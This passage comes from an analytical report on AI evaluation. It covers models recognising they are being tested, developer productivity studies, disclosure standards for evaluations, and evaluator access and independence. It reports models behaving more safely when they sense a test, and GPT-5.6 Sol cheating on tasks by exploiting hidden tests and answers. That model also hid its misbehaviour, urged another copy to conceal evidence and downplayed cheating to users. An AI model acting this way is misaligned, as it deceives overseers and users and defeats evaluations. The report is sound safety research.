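Although Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests, it mentioned them least. A fall in remarks about tests, such as the one Apollo saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, is therefore poor evidence that a model notices fewer tests. Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper bound on what it would notice by itself, provided it answers honestly. Unprompted remarks give a lower bound. For Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests, the bounds are about 43 percentage points apart.

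Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by reading a model's internal activity, with little success so far. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six models that separated test prompts from real ones, but it hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to print a special symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading internal activity reliably predicted the symbol, even though this model relied on conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions.

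In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concludes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Taken alone, this reasoning would make any result alarming. Evidence from outside the tests can show whether a model has improved or is evading detection, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found incidents that OpenAI shared with METR.

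### Whether recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. In a study that Donnelly and colleagues cite, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another study they cite, similar edits to the reasoning of freely downloadable models had at most small effects on their answers.

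Nayan and colleagues changed the description of a situation while keeping the harmful request the same. Across 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% with the original prompt to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and 12.2% when it called the situation real. Both descriptions may simply have made the models more cautious, so the drop with a grader is not clear evidence that models behave better when observed. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and description differed significantly from the original prompt. A model's ability to recognise tests was also a poor predictor of most other measures of its awareness and behaviour.

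Anthropic tried a more direct experiment on Opus 4.6. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one that indicated a test and one that didn't, and treated the difference in activity as a pattern for test awareness. They then weakened four such patterns, and unrelated ones as a control, while the model worked through a range of scenarios.

Weakening one of the four moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests and harmful operator instructions. The other three had much smaller effects. In scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero. The model's scores on two sets of biology questions did not change, so this experiment gave no sign of sandbagging.

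These results suggest that awareness of being tested makes Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer against misuse than it is. Anthropic offers another explanation, which is that the model spots misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and would do the same with real users. The near-zero results are not conclusive, because the experiment reduced the model's suspicion without eliminating it. In the blackmail scenario, internal signs of awareness remained fairly common even after the researchers had weakened them.

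### The assessment that Apollo declined to give

Apollo received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model's system card on 5 February, including a statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. According to the statement, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

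Heidari and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as a case in which awareness was high enough to make the evaluations unreliable, but they leave out the time that new experiments would have needed. In May, Apollo published an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of awareness Apollo had observed. A high rate therefore does not always prevent an assessment, and more time might have changed the outcome for Opus 4.6. Apollo's list of assessments, which runs to July 2026, includes no later Anthropic model and no explanation for the absence.

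AISI tested the same model over three working days and got a very different result, with the model remarking on a test in only 2.3% of interactions. The two organisations used different scenarios, and the measured rate of awareness depends on the scenarios as much as on the model. AISI found no sabotage of safety research, but cautioned that the model might behave differently when given a real opportunity and that the tests did not cover other kinds of risk.

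The system card gives the joint statement on Apollo's withdrawal its own heading, so *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, is unfair to say that Anthropic buried the withdrawal as a procedural footnote. The complaint has more force against later summaries. In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment, which drew on "external testing" among other sources, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, as METR (2026) notes in a review of that report. Under the joint statement, Apollo's work cannot support this claim, and AISI's three days of tests can support it only for the sabotage of safety research. A reader who sees only "external testing" would not know that one of the outside evaluators had declined to reach a conclusion.

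## Evidence from developers' work and deployed agents

Developers using an agent at work decide what to give it, correct it along the way and choose whether to keep the result, whereas in a test evaluators choose the tasks and define success. Researchers have studied such work through randomised trials, company records, public code and usage logs. Most of these studies measure people working with AI, so the results depend on the people as well as the agent.

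### METR's trial of experienced developers

In early 2025, AI tools made a group of experienced open-source developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of 16 developers. On average, they had five years of experience with their project, which had more than a million lines of code.

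The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The developers expected *S* to be −24%. Economists predicted −39% and machine-learning experts −38%. The measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers therefore expected to need 46 minutes but needed 71. After the trial, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

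Random assignment makes this good evidence about these developers and tools. The developers also defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so they could not make AI look better by splitting work into smaller tasks. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of large projects contributed to the slowdown, and expect that AI could still help people in small or unfamiliar projects.

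Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three earlier workplace experiments with 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a random group a tool that suggests code as they type. The developers given the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. However, a count of completed tasks can rise because people divide their work differently, and METR's design rules this out.

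### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It cut the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

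Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

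METR is considering running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but keen AI users might be even less willing to join. The results would also be noisier, because METR would be comparing different people.

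A cheaper approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. In a separate study, METR (2026) had a language model make these estimates for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. Dividing the estimates by the time the staff had spent gave time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper bounds on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. People also use AI for only part of the day, so someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 2.5 days' work that day.

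Epoch AI used a similar method on merged changes by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of the days a contributor worked on these changes in the second quarter of 2026, that day's output would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier and about 1% in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI also calls these estimates an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

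Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The amount of code can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't show whether that assumption is true.

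### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records cover all the changes developers submit, including those they would have held back from a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

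The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of other developers there whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This comparison was possible because developers started using AI at different times. If one developer's output rises by 50% while the comparison group's rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

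The main estimate from He and colleagues is a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The later growth is weaker evidence of an effect, since developers who get more done may also use AI more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

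The developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers therefore produced more code, but the study could not measure how useful it was.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers undo a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides not to patch it. Code that is merely harder to maintain would not show up here. People were also checking less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

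Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI was least helpful to people who knew a large, mature project well. The company also had an unlimited tool budget and many new projects, which made conditions unusually favourable for AI, so gains at other companies will probably be smaller.

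### From code to released software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

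| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

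[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* is how easily more of the earlier output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* were 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

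The number of releases may understate the gain, because each release could contain more than before. The study also covers only public projects. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, and the matching reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

App store data can help show whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps rose moderately across four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may be low quality, or people may not have discovered them yet.

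### What merge rates leave out

Merge rates for agents' work on public projects look like a real-world version of a test score. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that popular projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from agents, including 82.6% of those from Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot.

That difference is weak evidence about which agent writes better code. The median decision on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot's. Codex's code may have been better, or the developers who asked for it may have merged it themselves. The data also don't show how much developers checked the code before submitting it. If they submit only an agent's good attempts, its merge rate will be high however often it fails.

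A closed pull request is not always bad either. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read the discussions of 306 bug fixes that four agents had submitted and projects had closed without merging.

| Apparent reason for closing | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 |
| No activity for a set period | 53 |
| Wrong, incomplete or misdirected fix | 31 |
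| Agent failed or reached a usage limit | 26 |
| Failed build or tests, or broke existing features | 22 |
| Replaced by another change | 18 |
| Low priority or other loss of relevance | 5 |

Of the 155 pull requests closed for a clear reason, only 31 were closed because of how the agent had understood or carried out the fix. But maintainers may also ignore a fix that looks poor, so some of the pull requests closed for inactivity may have been bad fixes too. These counts therefore don't show what share of the fixes were bad. An outage counts as a failure when measuring whether a customer gets a bug fixed, but not when measuring the model's programming skill.

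Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests closely, 30 merged and 30 unmerged. In every merged case, reviewers had asked for specific changes and the agent had made them. Of the unmerged requests, ten failed over disagreements about design, seven were incomplete, and only two were incorrect or failed automatic checks. Some of these rejections reflect missing context, because an agent can't follow a design plan that nobody has written down. METR's blinded review by maintainers did not include the exchange with reviewers that helped the successful agents.

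### How long agents work unattended

Companies that sell agents can study real use in their logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) records how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

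METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours at the time. That figure is in human working time, whereas the log records how long the agent runs. If an agent finishes a five-hour task in 30 minutes, the log shows a 30-minute turn. If it stops halfway to ask a question, the log shows two 15-minute turns. Turns are also shorter when a model is faster, even if it is no less capable, and an agent stuck in a loop can have a very long turn without achieving anything.

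Anthropic concludes from the two measures that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The gap between 45 minutes and five hours does not support this, because the figures measure different things, and Anthropic says they are not directly comparable. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which is better evidence for the conclusion because it suggests that users' habits and improvements to the product also mattered.

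People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask a good question makes a turn shorter but can improve the result, and an agent can't get that benefit in a test where nobody answers.

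Logs provide less information about whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model judged each session's success from its transcript. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code.

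Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. When partial success also counted, the rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others. A session without firm evidence of success may still have succeeded, so neither measure is the same as a benchmark's pass rate. The model also judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert when a session goes well. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

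### Why field results and test scores differ

Shortly before METR published its slowdown result, it reported that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not generally useful.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a developer would need time *T* to do a task by hand, and spends time *c* prompting an agent, waiting for it and checking its work. The agent's result is usable with probability *p*, and otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The average time with AI is

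*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

so AI saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*.

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand (*T*) and prompting the agent and checking its work takes 20 (*c*), the agent must produce usable work on more than a third of its attempts to save time. Suppose half of its attempts pass automatic tests, but only a quarter meet the project's standards. The developer then needs 65 minutes on average with the agent, five more than by hand. A newcomer who would need three hours by hand would average 155 minutes with the same agent and save 25. An expert who could do the job in 15 minutes would lose time even if the agent never failed, because prompting and checking take 20.

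Developers can often repair a flawed result instead of starting again, which makes AI more useful than this calculation suggests. They can also learn which tasks an agent does well and give it only those. An agent that fails half of a test suite may then succeed on most of the tasks they give it.

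## What an evaluation report must disclose

If an agent passed half of a test suite, a company can't tell how the agent would do on the company's own work without knowing how the evaluator got that score. The report needs to state the claim, the tasks, the exact model version, the harness, the budget, the number of runs, any exclusions, the validity checks and the uncertainty. Most published results come with much less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) audited about 100,000 results from 30 organisations. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the audit could not find at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

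### What goes wrong when a detail is missing

An evaluation report must state what claim its results support, because readers will otherwise supply their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol can attack at least small networks with weak security and no active defences, once someone has given it access and told it to attack. Without that statement, a reader could draw the broader conclusion that the model can break into companies.

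A report must describe any changes to a benchmark, because the benchmark's name doesn't fully identify the tasks. When OpenAI tested o3, it changed a benchmark on laboratory protocols so that models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that such changes can improve a test, but only if the changes are explained in the report. Otherwise, a reader who compared o3 with models that took the easier version would underrate o3. A change in the time budget can also make a comparison misleading. OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite gives agents five hours to improve a small model, while the full benchmark gives them ten.

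A score listed under one model's name can include another model's answers. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the site DeepLearning.AI, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which included those answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a table labeled only "Fable 5" doesn't show which was used.

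The harness can matter even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its own harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day. OpenAI later revised five of its published metrics for the model, so reports also need dates and a record of corrections, like the one METR kept when it fixed its modelling error.

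Counts and margins of error help readers judge results from small samples. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11% of the easy challenges in one hacking suite and GPT-5.5 solved about 7%, a gap of two challenges (5 of 44 compared with 3 of 44). On AISI's expert hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% (±9.8 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (±11.6 points). If the two results are independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 points, so the ten-point lead could be due to chance.

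Validity checks can change the meaning of scores that people have already quoted. OpenAI dropped OPQA, one of its tests of AI research skill, after a review found that models could not have solved some of its problems under the test conditions. Earlier OPQA scores had therefore made models look weaker than they were.

### Four proposals for better reports

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for the reports that developers publish with new models. The authors come mostly from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research centre GovAI and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts. STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, though they say it would be fairly easy to extend. Its checklist asks for:

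- the threat the test relates to, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- an example question with the model's response, the number of questions and the scoring method
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods
- average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the performance of people on the same test, or a reason for not measuring it
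- what evidence would overturn the conclusions, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them

If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body. STREAM sets standards only for the report, so a report on a badly designed test can meet them if the developer describes the test fully.

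Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a much shorter summary. Their card lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. It also has room for safety results and outside risk assessments. They want developers to name a team that answers challenges to the claims, and to publish deadlines for its replies.

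Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. Six of its 11 capability scores had no stated metric, and the sections on safety and outside assessment were empty. The format makes such gaps easy to see. It works less well for agents because it has no separate fields for the harness, the token budget or repeated runs.

*Evaluation Cards* is a separate, similarly named project by a large coalition of academic and industry researchers. Its software collects published results and marks what is missing, instead of asking developers to fill in a form. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the evaluation settings, nobody can tell whether such differences come from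 the model or the test.

The audit's basic settings include the prompt template, the temperature and the maximum output length. An evaluator could publish all of these and still omit the harness, which often matters more for an agent. The software may also count a setting as missing if the developer published it outside the collected records.

OpenAI's playbook fits agents best. Evaluators following it should report the claim, the content of the tasks, the tools and safeguards in place, the harness, and the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. They should also explain how they looked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases affected the score. The playbook's list of required details leaves out confidence intervals and human performance, both of which STREAM requires. It also leaves out who paid the evaluator and who approved the text.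 A separate standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

Few of these ideas have become routine. Reuel and colleagues compared earlier formats, including STREAM and EvalCards, and concluded that most remain proposals, partly because filling in forms takes extra work. Their own software covers 5,816 models, but it can only show gaps, not fill them. OpenAI has followed some of its own advice. It gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and its system card for that model plots many scores against the amount of reasoning.

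OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own product. It has an interest in this because testing in Codex could raise the scores it advertises, though a higher score can also count against it by triggering stricter safeguards. Its stated reason is that users are likely to work through such an interface, and that a stripped-down one could hide a dangerous capability. That is a good reason when the claim is about the most a model can do.

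The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has a similar interest. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which it published, says outside assessments complement internal ones but do not replace them, and describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders. The reasons given are that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can test rigorously and securely. Both may be true, but the arrangement also lets the company under assessment decide how much scrutiny it gets.

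### What counts as appropriate access

A report should say what access the evaluator had to the model, because an evaluator who can only send it questions can't support the same claims as one who can examine its internal activity. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

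The Code says that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but it doesn't specify what access evaluators should get in each case. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the Code's terms. This matching is the paper's own interpretation, not the Commission's.

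| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor update or low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | See some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | Large jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3, white-box | Examine all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

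A report should also state how long evaluators had access to the model, because they need time to repair their tests and follow up on unexpected results. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest category in Charnock and colleagues' scheme is more than 20 working days.

The labels are not yet precise enough to replace a description of the access evaluators had. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts raw written reasoning and some retraining in AL2. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with black-box access sometimes see the reasoning, and list retraining under white-box access. "AL2" alone could therefore refer to either definition. METR listed what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is clearer than giving a label.

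### The case for deeper access and the security objections

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less useful because models recognise them, sometimes without writing that they have. With deeper access, an evaluator could look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, or suppress those signs and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

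Apollo's best evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An evaluator must be able to edit the model's reasoning to run this experiment. Apollo also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, while its internal activity showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5%.

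Apollo asks for access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to retrain the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks that outside evaluators get the equivalent of whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This last request is the easiest to defend, since the developer has already built the tools.

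Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that awareness always affects black-box results, since similar edits to some other models' reasoning had little effect. Deeper access does not guarantee an answer either, since Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect unspoken recognition and failed. Apollo, as an evaluator, also stands to benefit from wider access. But access to a developer's systems can reveal problems that tests of a model alone would not. METR describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

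The main objection is security. Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test

Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could work out parts of a model's design from its token probabilities, or carry know-how from one developer to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up staff time and could delay a release.

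These are reasons to control access, but they don't show that developers should refuse it. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and point to measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Technical tools that let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets are less mature and still inefficient for large computations. The evidence on the size of the risks is thin. Hurel and colleagues rate their severity using workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not a record of how often evaluators have caused leaks.

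### Who pays and who approves publication

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with money or free use of its models, and says that the compensation doesn't depend on the results. Some assessors decline it. METR accepts free model access but no payment, so it has no fee to lose. It still needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

The power to approve publication threatens independence more directly. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased OpenAI models and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt lets researchers publish academic work based on the public version of a model. An evaluator who finds a problem before release may therefore need permission to warn anyone outside the company.

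OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

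METR has also said what an earlier review removed from its GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato, who worked on the report, lists details of the assurances METR had asked OpenAI for, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He says none of this affected the conclusions. That is reassuring about the GPT-5 report, but it can't show whether the right to block has kept other findings from being published.

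The public sometimes learns the results of outside tests only from the developer. In the executive summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes METR's testing in one sentence, saying that the findings were consistent with its own assessment. METR's list of model evaluation reports includes one on Claude Opus 5.5 but none on Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. This may simply be due to a lack of time, but without a report from METR, readers can't check whether it attached conditions to its findings.

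Developers can give evaluators better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR published an uncomfortable conclusion, that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. METR also had the right to say what Anthropic had removed from the October assessment. This is another improvement because it lets a developer protect its secrets without hiding that something is missing.

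### METR's report and OpenAI's summary of it

METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's system card of 9 July summarizes them in one paragraph, clearly labels the summary as OpenAI's own, and links to the original.

| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts | No figures |
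| Reliability | None of the figures is a robust measurement | The result is not a robust measurement |
| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness | An unusually high rate |
| Examples of cheating | Exploits to reveal hidden tests, and extraction of hidden code that contained the answer | None |
| Possible causes | The model's own tendencies, the harness prompts and the task wording | Better instruction following and training for persistence |
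| Concealment | The model hid misbehaviour, and in some incidents tried to get another copy to hide evidence | Not mentioned |
| Basis for judging capability | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend | Evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| Conclusion on AI research | The model would not fully automate it and does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold | The model would not fully automate it |
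| Future models | Much less visible misbehaviour could be a cause for concern | Not mentioned |
| Independence | OpenAI had to approve the post | Not mentioned |

The summary keeps METR's most important caveat and its main conclusion, but it omits the figures, so readers can't see how much the estimate depends on how cheating is treated. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked evaluators in its playbook to disclose this kind of effect.

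Leaving out the concealment makes OpenAI's explanation more convincing than it should be. Persistence could explain why a model takes a forbidden shortcut to finish a task, but not why it would hide the shortcut afterwards. OpenAI does report elsewhere in the same card that AISI found the model often played down its cheating in messages to users, so a reader of the whole card will learn of the problem.

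A report should also make clear which thresholds its conclusion does not cover. OpenAI's card says that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach the High level for AI self-improvement. METR concludes only that the model does not reach Critical, a higher bar, so its conclusion does not independently support OpenAI's stronger claim.

METR's report doesn't state how often the model cheated, how many runs METR scored or what token budget it used. Transformer also criticises METR for spending much of a brief report on reassurance. METR argues that OpenAI caught and disclosed the misbehaviour, which suggests it would catch worse behaviour too, but we can't infer how many incidents OpenAI missed from the ones it caught.

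OpenAI's summary of AISI's work gives rates of attempted cheating of 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder, citing AISI's own study, reports 12.6% and 11.4% respectively, which reverses the order of the two models. The tasks, the runs or the definition of cheating may have differed, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give enough detail to tell.

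## How results are summarised and disputed in policy debate

In December 2025, METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, its highest estimate at the time. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR attributed the high upper bound to a shortage of long tasks and said a horizon of more than 20 hours would surprise it.

The announcement, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, also gave an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached. Opus 4.5 had therefore set a record at the 50% success rate but not at 80%.

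### How the qualifications disappeared

The news site The Decoder reported the result in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The headline doesn't give the success rate or explain that five hours is how long the tasks take a person. The article gives the 50% rate, the 27-minute figure and METR's doubts about the upper limit, so the headline could mainly mislead people who read nothing else.

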